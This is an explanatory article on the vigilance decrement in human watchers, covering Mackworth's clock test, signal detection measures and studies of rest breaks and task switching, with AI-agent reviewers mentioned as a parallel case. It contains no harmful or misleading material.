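# Keeping Reviewers Alert: Rest Breaks, Feedback and Planted Test Signals

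## Why people miss more as a watch goes on, and how the loss is measured

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long period. Radar operators, baggage screeners, factory inspectors and doctors who read screening X-rays all need it, because they must catch the few harmful items among many harmless ones. People who review the actions of AI agents (programs that edit files, run commands or send messages on a user's behalf) face a similar task. Decades of research, mostly on much simpler work, have found that people tend to detect fewer of the rare events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they call an event that the watcher is supposed to report a signal. The main remedies are rest, a change of task, feedback on performance, and artificial signals planted among the real material. Choosing between them depends on knowing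 what declines, which researchers have found harder to establish than the decline itself.

The research began in the Second World War. British observers on radar patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines as their flights went on, despite long training and strong reasons to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a laboratory version of the job.

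### Mackworth's clock test

*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the apparatus. A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around a blank dial every second. Now and then it moved 0.6 inches instead, and the watcher had to press a key when they saw this double jump. Anyone expecting the jump could see it easily. About 12 double jumps came in each half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, so fewer than one movement in a hundred was a signal.

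Detections fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. Later experiments gave similar results. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) drew an average curve through the results of 37 studies with simple visual signals. The average loss was 10 percentage points, with half of it occurring by 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35.

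A gap that closes quickly while it is wide and more slowly as it narrows would produce this pattern. If half of the remaining loss occurs every 15 minutes, a watcher who will eventually lose 10 points has lost 5 after 15 minutes, 8 after 35 minutes and more than 9 after an hour, which is close to Teichner's curve. The gap may be between how many signals the watcher expects and how many come. Teichner noted that experimenters usually gave a short practice in which signals came much faster than in the watch. A watcher fresh from such practice expects too many signals and would correct most of the error early on. The gap may instead be between the effort watchers make and the effort they can sustain. If they use up effort faster than they recover it, performance should drop until it reaches a level they can keep up.

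The often-repeated 15-minute figure is only a rough estimate. Teichner fitted the curves by eye. Few of the studies had measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, so he used each study's best score in the first half-hour as the starting level. A best score is partly luck, so this exaggerates the fall that follows. Many studies also scored detections in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides any fall within the first block. Losses varied widely, with detection falling by less than 10 points in about half the studies and by more in the rest. Teichner also left out tasks with a continuously sweeping clock hand because their losses were usually far larger. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the smooth curve fits group averages well but individuals poorly.

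### Sensitivity and threshold

The simplest measure of a watcher's performance is the hit rate, H, the share of signals the watcher reports. Showing why detection has fallen also requires the false alarm rate, F, the share of harmless items the watcher reports as signals.

Signal detection theory connects the two. Each item gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap, so the watcher has to settle on a threshold and report whatever exceeds it. Two numbers describe the result:

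d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the watcher can tell signals from harmless items, as the distance between the average signal and the average harmless item. The decision threshold, c, measures how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting a signal. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, and positive when the watcher is reluctant to report.

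Suppose a watcher begins with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms. Then d' = 1.036 + 1.645 = 2.68, which See classes as moderately easy discrimination, and c = −(1.036 − 1.645)/2 = 0.30. An hour later the hit rate is 75 percent. If false alarms have doubled to 10 percent, d' has fallen to 0.674 + 1.282 = 1.96 while c is still 0.30, so the watcher has become worse at telling signals from harmless items. If false alarms have instead dropped to 2.24 percent, d' is still 0.674 + 2.007 = 2.68 but c has risen to 0.67, so the watcher can tell signals from harmless items as well as before but needs more evidence before reporting one.

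| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| An hour later, if sensitivity has dropped | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| An hour later, if the threshold has risen | 75% | 2.24% | 2.68 | 0.67 |
| An hour later, if the watcher ignores about 12% of items | 75% | 4.4% | 2.38 | 0.52 |

The last row is a complication because a watcher who looks away or daydreams for part of the time reports nothing during those lapses, so hits and false alarms fall by the same proportion. In the formulas, this looks like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher threshold, although neither has changed while the watcher is paying attention.

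Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people miss more because their threshold for reporting a signal rises or because their sensitivity falls. Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the dispute in *The vigilance decrement*. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the threshold rose while sensitivity held steady, but Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity fell. In 1977 John Swets reported that the threshold consistently became stricter over time, while sensitivity fell only in some experiments, by about a fifth. Raja Parasuraman limited these exceptions to tasks in which items come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues widened the range again with a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed some loss of sensitivity.

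Some of that loss of sensitivity is probably an artefact of measurement. Most watchers in these experiments raise almost no false alarms, so a further drop is hard to detect. Suppose a watcher detects 85 percent of signals and wrongly reports one harmless item in a thousand. If only the watcher's threshold for reporting a signal rises, and hits drop to 75 percent, false alarms should drop to about one in 3,600. A session with a thousand harmless items is too short to show that change. An analyst who enters one in a thousand both times will calculate a fall in d' from 4.13 to 3.76, even though the watcher's sensitivity never changed. In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues added decoys that resembled the signals, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to signals and decoys alone, the threshold still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

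Newer methods vary the strength of the signal, which lets researchers estimate lapses separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults and found a higher threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to data from 553 people in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* and found that the threshold and lapses accounted for the decline. The rising threshold is therefore the best-established part of the decrement, and lapses are probably part of it too. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss altogether, and the evidence supports them for fast, demanding tasks.

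### What a remedy can change

A remedy can raise detection throughout the watch, flatten the decline, or make the watcher report more readily. Suppose again that watchers detect 85 percent of signals early in a watch and 75 percent late. A sharper display that raised those figures to 93 and 83 percent would raise detection throughout but leave the 10-point decline unchanged. A break that kept early detection at 85 percent and raised late detection to 84 percent would flatten the decline.

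A remedy that makes people report more readily lowers c, so hits and false alarms rise together. For the watcher whose threshold had risen, it could bring late detection back from 75 to 85 percent without improving the ability to tell signals from harmless items. Among 10,000 items of which 100 are signals, that watcher would catch 10 more signals and raise about 270 more false alarms. This may be well worth it if a miss means a bomb on an aircraft and a false alarm means opening a bag, but it may not be if each false alarm stops somebody's work for an hour.

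Someone who looks only at hits can easily mistake a lower threshold for a real gain in sensitivity. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare early and late rates of both hits and false alarms, with and without the remedy. Hemmerich and colleagues complain that many studies report only an average for the whole session, and that few use signal detection measures.

A low detection rate also does not show that detection declined during the watch. One of the recent vigilance failures that See lists is from 2006, when baggage screeners at Newark airport failed 20 of 22 undercover tests. That result does not show that the screeners were any better at the start of their shifts. If they were not, a rest break would not fix the problem.

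### Rival explanations

The most widely held theory is that watching uses up some limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. If so, rest should help, and so should a lighter load, such as slower presentation or signals that stand out more. Extra work should make the decline in performance worse. Consistent with this theory, the decline tends to be larger in more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep aggravates it.

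People also find watching hard work. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students spend 50 minutes inspecting images of electronic parts, one every three seconds, 5 percent of them faulty. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed it for each good part and held back for faulty ones, a routine that other researchers had designed to induce mindless responding. Detection declined in both groups. Both rated the workload near the top of the scale, far higher than other students rated sorting cards, and both came out more distressed. The researchers concluded that watchers are trying hard and running short of capacity. The ratings do not quite prove this, since forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also tiring, and both groups ended the watch less engaged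 than the card sorters. Nobody has yet identified what this capacity is, though some studies link the decline to changes in blood flow in the brain. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory qualitative and vague at best.

Other researchers explain the decline by boredom. On their account, a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so attention drifts to the watcher's own thoughts. In one version, attentional resources stay constant but the watcher's control over them weakens. In another, the watcher unconsciously weighs the value of continuing against the value of thinking about something else. If boredom is the cause, variety, interruptions, a more engaging task or a reward should help, and switching to different work might help as much as rest. People report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and they sometimes do better when a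 task becomes more varied or when they have a second one to do. Rewards also help, although Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that the improvement is brief. However, harder tasks often produce steeper declines, which favours the rival account. Some theorists combine the two accounts by proposing that people perform best at moderate demand, but experiments have not always reproduced this pattern.

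According to the last theory, watchers at first expect more signals than there are, then learn that signals are rare and report fewer to match. Klein and Feltmate describe Angus Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, which found that people at first make more reports than there are signals and then cut back towards one report per signal. This theory explains the rising threshold better than the other two do, and it also explains why so much of the loss comes early. If it is right, making signals more common, for instance by planting some, should help, while rest alone should do little.

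Mackworth's own experiments are hard to reconcile with a pure form of the theory. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, recounts that a half-hour break after the first half-hour brought a full recovery. In another condition, Mackworth showed watchers an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone after an hour and warned them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference to their performance. Perhaps a break lets people start again with inflated expectations, and perhaps a verbal warning affects expectations less than experience of actual signals does. The theory needs additions like these to explain the results.

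These explanations are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one of them will ever be enough. A tired watcher may also be bored and have learned to expect nothing. So a remedy's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. A planted signal, for example, both changes what the watcher expects and breaks the monotony.

### Does the decline occur in real jobs?

In 1987 Robert Mackie, who had edited a NATO-backed volume on vigilance ten years earlier, asked in the journal *Human Factors* whether the field was ready to recommend countermeasures. He objected that laboratory tasks may give a misleading picture of real jobs. The traditional experiment, according to See, has a plain display, a single source of information and one kind of faint, brief signal modelled on wartime radar, and the watcher only has to press a key. A baggage screener searches cluttered images for many kinds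 of object and has to act on what turns up. Laboratory subjects are often students with a few minutes' practice, and nothing happens if they miss a signal. Peter Hancock goes further, arguing that the experiment itself produces the decrement by making people watch something they have no reason to care about.

See answers that more realistic studies have so far shown no major differences from the laboratory findings. In one of them, 42 professional security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of staged video from diamond-processing plants; about 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60 percent in the second. But these operators still knew they were in a study. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work, and their results conflicted.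 A brief wartime report described a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes. A later study, which mixed simulated aircraft into the live radar picture of North American air defence, found no decline overall, though See adds that one did appear on the midnight shift.

In by far the largest test, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed 360 specialists in England reading the mammograms of more than a million women. They counted a cancer as missed if symptoms revealed it within three years. Across 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours' work for most readers, the share of cancers detected did not fall. But the readers called back fewer women for further tests, with the rate falling from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent at the 200th case. Their sensitivity held steady and their threshold rose, as in the third row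 of the table above, but they did not miss measurably more cancers. This is probably because they began by calling back almost anyone with a suspicious sign, so the women they stopped calling back were nearly all healthy. The same shift seems to have reduced detection in a Norwegian programme, where false alarms fell by 19 percent and detected cancers by 5 percent over the first hundred cases.

The English result shows that people can look for rare events for two hours without their performance declining, but it does not mean that professionals are immune to decline. These readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks, so they could stop when they felt their attention slipping. The researchers checked whether readers who worked long sessions differed from the rest, and found the same pattern at every session length. However, the study could not show what would happen to readers who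 were made to continue.

Some laboratory tasks show no loss either. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance stayed stable for the whole session. People also differ by age. In *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (2022), older adults sustained their attention longer than younger ones.

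Tasks that require people to judge meaning are the laboratory tasks most similar to reading through an agent's actions, and their results have been particularly inconsistent. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, told people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds four three-digit numbers appeared, and people had to judge whether the set indicated normal or malicious activity. Among the 180 people analysed, neither hits nor false alarms changed clearly between the first and last four minutes. People lapsed slightly more often, on about 7 percent of trials instead of 5, but their estimates of the numbers also grew more accurate. However, the watch lasted only 12 minutes, and one item in five was a signal, a far higher share than a screener or radar operator sees.

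## Rest breaks and the length of a watch

Rest is the oldest remedy for the decrement. Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock. *The vigilance decrement* reports that a telephone call during the watch also helped, but urging people to be especially attentive did not. Since a telephone call is hardly a rest, it is unclear why breaks help. They may restore watchers' capacity or will to attend, only interrupt the monotony, or return watchers' threshold for reporting a signal to its starting level.

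Hits and false alarms together can partly separate these possibilities. In the earlier example, the watcher's threshold rose, so hits dropped from 85 to 75 percent and false alarms from 5 to 2.24 percent. If a break restores both original figures, it has lowered the threshold without changing sensitivity. If hits return to 85 percent while false alarms stay at 2.24 percent, d' has risen from 2.68 to 3.04, and the watcher has become better at telling signals from harmless items. Donald Broadbent suspected in 1961 that rest works by lowering the threshold, but most experiments on breaks have not reported the figures needed to check.

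Detection after the break also has to be higher than among people who kept working over the same period, because watchers sometimes improve near the end of a session without any rest. The improvement has to last, too. A break that improves detection for only five minutes in an hour is of little use, and an experiment that ends ten minutes after the break can easily make it look better than it is.

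### The Fort Bliss experiments

The clearest evidence for rest comes from the US Army. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a 13-inch ring of 20 small red lamps. The lamps lit one after another for about a tenth of a second each, so a single light seemed to circle the ring 12 times a minute. Occasionally a lamp failed to light, and the trainee pressed a hand-held button on noticing this signal. Four lamps were due to light each second, so one in 600 failed at 24 signals an hour, and one in 2,400 at 6 signals an hour.

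In experiment IV, with 24 signals an hour, 20 trainees watched continuously for 90 minutes. Another 20 watched for the same time but left the booth for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours. Detection fell markedly and stayed low in the group that watched continuously, but remained high and almost constant in the group that took breaks. Experiment V repeated the comparison with 40 trainees at 6 signals an hour, and the results were similar. Both differences were significant at p < .01, which means that if rest made no difference, gaps this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

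The statistical test compared the groups' detection over the whole session, so the claim that rest prevented the decline depends on the shape of the curves. At the lower signal rate, each trainee had only three signals per half-hour, so each point on a curve is based on just 60 chances to detect a signal. Bergum and Lehr also gave no false alarm rates for these experiments, so it is unclear whether the rested trainees were more alert or had become readier to press the button. The researchers thought shorter pauses might work equally well but did not test any.

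Another of their experiments, experiment XI, tested whether knowing the length of a watch affects detection. Twenty trainees knew the session would last 135 minutes and could check the time. Another 20 handed in their watches and did not know when the session would end. Detection in the second group declined and then levelled off. The first group did worse than the second in the middle of the session, but their detections rose by 18 percent between the fourth of five periods and the last. Knowing the length did not help them overall. Still, they could not have improved without a rest if they had run out of capacity, so part of the decline during a long watch is probably due to people holding back effort.

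A later experiment did record false alarms. Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011), in *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, tested 98 people for the Canadian military, which wanted to keep drone operators alert. Half listened for bursts of noise that were slightly shorter than usual, and half watched for a bar that stayed on the screen more briefly than usual. Each person was given 40 items a minute, and one in 40 was a signal. After 30 minutes some people left the room for a five-minute break while others carried on, and then everyone did a final ten minutes.

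Listeners who had rested caught significantly more signals in the final ten minutes than listeners who had not. Their d' was also higher, and their false alarms kept falling after the break. A lower threshold would have raised false alarms, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. People watching the screen also detected more signals after the break, but they did not do significantly better than those who had worked without one. Each group had only 11 to 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

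How people spend a short break may matter little. In *The impact of breaks on sustained attention*, Rees, Wiggins and colleagues compared five kinds of five-minute break with no break. According to a summary by Florida Tech, people who took any of the breaks did better in the next 20 minutes than people who took none, whether they sat in silence, watched a music video or did as they liked.

### How soon the decline returns

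Very short breaks seem to help if they come often. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins had people watch a clock-like dial for double jumps of the pointer while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* reports that people who worked without breaks found fewer double jumps and responded to the flashes more slowly as time went on. Both changes were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes.

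Jenkins also noticed that people responding quickly to the light were at their best both in spotting double jumps and in avoiding false reports. A lower threshold for reporting a jump would have produced more false reports, so he seems to have been measuring alertness itself. This makes it more plausible that his interruptions restored attention, although he did not show it directly. Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review still lists interruptions among the things that can slow or even eliminate the decline.

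Longer breaks bring a larger recovery at first. In another 1958 experiment, by McCormack, response times lengthened over a 40-minute watch and then improved after an interruption, more so when the interruption was longer. But recovery from a longer break may also wear off faster. In 2016 Julian Lim's group at the National University of Singapore had 71 people listen to a tone every three seconds. One tone in four grew quieter in its last twentieth of a second, and people had to click when they heard this. They worked for three 15-minute blocks. Between blocks they took breaks of one, five or ten minutes, with each person's two breaks differing in length.

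The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's response times in each block and compared the end of one line with the start of the next. The first break cut the average response time from 501 to 448 milliseconds, and the second from 498 to 459. Ten-minute breaks gave the largest gain, but people then slowed down more steeply than after one-minute breaks. By extrapolating the lines, the researchers estimated that people were back at their pre-break speed about six minutes after a one-minute break, seven minutes after a five-minute break and five minutes after a ten-minute break. These times varied widely between people, and the averages do not differ significantly.

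The group attributes this pattern to people putting in more effort after a long rest than they can sustain. Some of the pattern may also come from the line-fitting, since a line that starts too low by chance will tend to climb too steeply, making a large recovery and a fast decline appear together. When the researchers allowed for each person's starting speed, the correlation between recovery and decline weakened from −0.58 to −0.47 for the first break. *Modulating rest-break length induces differential recruitment of automatic and controlled attentional processes* (Lim, Teng and colleagues, 2016) also found a larger recovery and a steeper decline after longer breaks.

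This evidence is weaker for missed signals than for speed. In the experiment with 71 people, the hit rate fell from block to block, but the length of the break made no difference to it. Signals were also far more frequent, at one item in four, than in Bergum and Lehr's lamp task.

Research on shift work suggests that the benefit of a break lasts somewhat longer. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of how controllers' shifts are organised, cites two studies by Tucker and colleagues in which attention improved after a break, but only for about the first half-hour back. The same review calls for a break after every two hours of continuous work. If the half-hour figure is right, a controller on that schedule works for about an hour and a half before each break without any benefit from the last one.

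Several short breaks may therefore do more than one long one. Sharpe, Trotter and Hale (2025), in *Sustaining student concentration*, compared the two in 90-minute university seminars with 253 students. Some seminars had a single ten-minute break in the middle, and others had a 90-second break every ten minutes. A quiz at the end had one question on each part of the seminar. With the single break, the average score was 40 percent on the material just before the break, 71 percent on the material just after it and 55 percent on the part after that. With short breaks, the scores were steadier and averaged 65 percent overall, against 56 percent with the single break.

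The quiz tested memory as well as attention, and the students were not watching for rare events. They had also learned at the start of the course that regular breaks were supposed to help, which may have improved their scores. The advantage of the short breaks was no longer significant by the last question. However, the benefit of the long break faded quickly, which agrees with the Singapore researchers' findings on response times.

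### Letting people choose their breaks

People know something about their own tiredness, so letting them decide when and how long to rest might work better than a timetable. Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021), in *'I need a break'*, tested the effect of letting people choose the length. One group chose how long their break would be. Each member of a second group got a break as long as one that somebody in the first group had picked, which separates the effect of choosing from the effect of the break's length. A third group worked without a break.

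Detection declined over the session in all three groups. The people who had chosen raised fewer false alarms than those who had not, but they were also more reluctant to report signals in general, so choice seems to have raised their threshold for reporting. Distress rose and engagement fell in every group, so choice did not prevent strain. The decline in detection does not fit easily with Bergum and Lehr's nearly flat curves. However, a break can raise detection for a while without stopping a decline over the whole session, which may fully account for the difference between the two results.

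The English mammogram readers could choose when to stop and how long to rest. They called back fewer women as a session went on, but their detection of cancers did not fall. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted any pause of 20 minutes or more as the end of a session, so the higher call-back rate at the start of a session is at least partly the rate readers return to after a rest.

A compulsory break could then do harm. If it returned readers from their call-back rate at the 200th case to their rate at the start of a session, they would call back 142 more women in every 10,000, and the English data give little reason to expect that they would find more cancers. The balance of benefit and harm might differ in the Norwegian programme, where readers detected slightly fewer cancers as they went on. In either country, a break would mainly change the readers' threshold for calling women back,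 and its value would depend on whether that threshold was right at the start of the session.

### The 20-minute limit on X-ray screening

Airport screeners in the European Union may look at X-ray images of passengers' bags for up to 20 minutes at a stretch. They must then take a ten-minute break or do another task, as Sterchi (2023) explains in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?* The rule is a precaution against falling performance, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that it is not based on clear evidence about how long screeners can keep going.

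At a checkpoint the rule wastes fairly little working time, because a screener can spend the next ten minutes loading trays or searching bags. More time is lost when screeners work in a separate room and receive the images remotely, since fewer other jobs are at hand. Oslo Airport was introducing remote screening when it took part in a study of rest breaks, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre for airport security. Professional screeners did a simulated version of the job for 60 minutes, deciding whether each bag was "OK" or "NOT OK". One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through.

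Buser and colleagues found no drop in performance over the hour in either group, and the breaks did not affect performance. Screeners got steadily faster, and they raised fewer false alarms in the second 20 minutes than in the first. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (2019) likewise describes a shift, near the start of the task, in how readily screeners reported a threat. This is similar to what happened to the mammogram readers. The screeners who had breaks did report less distress.

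A rising threshold makes it harder to tell whether performance has really held up. The usual measure, d', assumes that signals vary as much as harmless items in the evidence they give. Prohibited items probably vary more, since a gun seen from the side is obvious and a knife seen edge-on may be almost invisible. By changing the share of bags that contained a prohibited item, which moved the screeners' threshold, Buser and colleagues found that another measure described their sensitivity better:

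dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless items divided by the spread of the signals. When the two are equal, s is 1 and dₐ is the same as d'. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* puts s at about 0.6 for X-ray screening. Suppose a screener begins with 85 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms and ends with 79 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms. Sensitivity measured by d' rises from 2.32 to 2.45, but measured by dₐ it stays at about 2.2, which indicates that the screener has only become more reluctant to report. An analyst using d' could therefore miss a small loss of sensitivity during a watch, because the rising threshold for reporting would raise d'.

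Staying alert was also easier in the simulation than in real screening. One bag in eight held a prohibited item in the condition for which the researchers' later work gives details, whereas an airport screener may go weeks without seeing a real weapon. The screeners also all knew that researchers were studying them and that a session would last an hour at most.

Sterchi accepts that the laboratory results do not prove that screeners can work for an hour at an airport. In work published in 2023, the group then tracked screeners' hits, the share of bags they rejected and the time they took over each image, at low, average and high workloads. Sterchi concludes that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seem feasible if screeners can stop sooner when they need to. This is longer than the rule permits but well short of the hour screeners managed in the simulation.

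Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez had found a less reassuring result in 2016. They used airport records from threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of prohibited items into the images of passengers' bags. When bags came quickly, screeners detected fewer of these pictures as a session went on. The result is credible because laboratory studies have also tended to find the steepest losses when items come fast. Detection rates alone do not show whether the screeners had become less sensitive or more reluctant to report, but either change could let weapons through.

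These findings conflict less than they seem to. A screener in a quiet room with a steady flow of images may work for 40 minutes with little loss of accuracy, while one facing a long queue may start to miss things well before that. A time limit that varied with the rate of bags would fit the evidence better than a fixed 20 minutes but would be harder to enforce.

### When to break, and for how long

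Teichner's average curve can be used to estimate roughly how much rest could improve detection at most. Suppose the detection rate starts at 85 percent and falls towards 75 percent, with the remaining gap halving every 15 minutes, and that every break restores it to 85 percent. The table shows the average detection rate for different lengths of work between breaks, and the number of people needed to keep one post filled if each break lasts ten minutes.

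| Work between breaks | Average detection | People per post |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 81.5% | 1.50 |
| 40 minutes | 79.6% | 1.25 |
| 60 minutes | 78.4% | 1.17 |
| 120 minutes | 76.8% | 1.08 |

Cutting the stretch of work from an hour to 20 minutes would catch about three more signals in every hundred, but it would require nearly 30 percent more people unless reviewers did something useful during their ten-minute breaks. At an airport, that improvement may be well worth the extra staff. A single experiment could miss a difference this small, so a finding that breaks had no effect on detection does not rule it out. The gain would be smaller if breaks restore only part of the loss or if their benefit disappears within minutes.

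Jenkins's schedule looks much better by the same arithmetic. With 30 seconds off in every five and a half minutes, average detection would be nearly 84 percent, and a post would need only 1.1 people. But this assumes that 30 seconds restores as much as ten minutes, which is doubtful because response times recovered less after the Singapore group's shortest breaks. The evidence for frequent short breaks is mainly one old experiment and some quiz scores. None of these experiments divided the same total rest in different ways and compared both hits and false alarms on a task with rare signals.

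The evidence on timing is a little clearer. Where detection declines, most of the loss usually comes in the first half-hour, so a first break after two hours comes too late to prevent it. Half an hour of work followed by ten minutes of rest kept detection high at Fort Bliss, and no later research suggests that a longer stretch would have worked better on such a dull task. For skilled people doing more varied work, such as the mammogram readers and the screeners in the simulation, detection held up for an hour or more, so there was no decline for breaks to reverse. An organisation would have to measure hits and false alarms early and late in its own shifts to know whether detection declines. Even if it doesn't, the organisation might want to keep the breaks, because the screeners who had them were less distressed.

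## Changing the task, sharing the watch and being supervised

Schumann and colleagues, in a review of research on breaks, write that a rest break combines distance from the task, a change of activity and recovery. If most of the benefit comes from the change of activity, people could spend the break on other useful work, and nobody would have to cover for them. Under the limited-capacity theory, other work should help only to the extent that it spares the capacity that watching uses, whereas under the boredom theory even demanding work should help, provided it is different.

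Researchers have mostly tested a one-off switch, which interrupts the watch with another task for a few seconds or minutes. Employers more often rotate people between jobs on a schedule. Giving watchers a second task while they keep watching adds to their load without giving them any time away.

### Switches lasting seconds

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that the goal of a watch fades when people hold it in mind for too long, much as they soon stop noticing the unchanging feel of their clothes. If so, briefly putting the goal aside and taking it up again should prevent the decline.

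*Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*, from the University of Illinois News Bureau, describes an experiment in which 84 people in four groups worked on a repetitive 50-minute task. One group did nothing else. Two groups first memorised four digits and were told to respond if any of them appeared on the screen, but only one of these groups saw the digits, which appeared twice. The last group saw the same digits but was told to ignore them. Performance held steady in the group that responded to the digits and dropped in the other three. Neither remembering the digits nor seeing them was enough to prevent the drop, and switching tasks seemed to matter.

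Later experiments did not confirm the benefit of two interruptions in 50 minutes, which would have been an easy remedy. Each group in the original study had only about 21 people. In 2012 William Helton and Paul Russell of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand gave 498 people a visual watching task. Some people briefly switched to another task, some saw cues unrelated to the watching task, and others did neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts in every group. The researchers found substantial evidence that the switches had no effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

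In 2014 they and H. A. Ross tried again with a task in which people judged the lengths of lines. Switches again made no difference to the decline. The first rest break reversed it, but the second did not. The switches came late in the session, so this experiment could not show whether earlier switches would have prevented the decline. But the larger 2012 experiment is a good reason not to rely on interruptions this brief.

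### A few minutes of different work

Longer interruptions look more promising. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) had 521 students watch small ovals that appeared every 1.2 seconds. The students pressed a key when an oval was 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of the usual 20, which happened 18 percent of the time. After three and a half minutes, they had an interruption of just under two minutes. Some students rested while the screen showed how much time was left, and some kept watching ovals. Others watched for the letter O among Ds and reversed Ds, and the rest did a memory task with either letters or the positions of dots. Everyone then watched ovals for just under two more minutes.

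Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

| Activity during the interruption | A′ just before | A′ just after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for letters | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
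| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Watching ovals without a pause | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Sensitivity clearly rose only after rest and clearly fell only after uninterrupted watching. Any of the other tasks was better than carrying on. But in the first experiment, which had 266 students and shorter blocks, students who switched to watching for letters lost as much sensitivity as those who carried on with the ovals, about 0.025 in each group.

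Some of these changes may come from shifts in the threshold for reporting signals. For the watcher in the earlier example whose threshold rose while d' stayed at 2.68, A′ drops from 0.946 to 0.929. The session also lasted only seven minutes, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit of a switch would last in a real shift.

Helton and Russell take the order of the results as evidence for limited capacity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They had predicted that remembering letters would interfere least, since it requires neither spatial memory nor a sustained watch. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders of the five conditions fit their prediction, so the probability of a match by luck is 1.7 percent. But a boredom theorist would also put uninterrupted watching last, and most people would guess that rest comes first. With those two places fixed, 2 of the 6 remaining orders fit,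 and the probability rises to one in three. The comparison between rest and the memory tasks is better evidence, because resting meant waiting out a countdown, which is hardly more stimulating than a memory task, yet it helped more.

Brandon Ralph and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. About 160 people did a spatial watching task. In the middle, some rested, some switched to a different, demanding spatial task, and others carried on. Both rest and the demanding task reduced the slowing of responses. In a second experiment, people rated the demanding task as harder than the watch, but said the watch was more boring and their minds wandered more often during it. If watching drains a capacity for spatial attention, a harder spatial task should have drained it further, so this result favours boredom as the explanation. However, all three groups in the first experiment detected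 signals equally accurately, so it shows that changing tasks can preserve speed but not that it can preserve detection.

In both sets of results, people who switched to another spatial task slowed down less than people who carried on with the same one. The results differ mainly on whether rest helps even more than switching, so they conflict less than the theories do.

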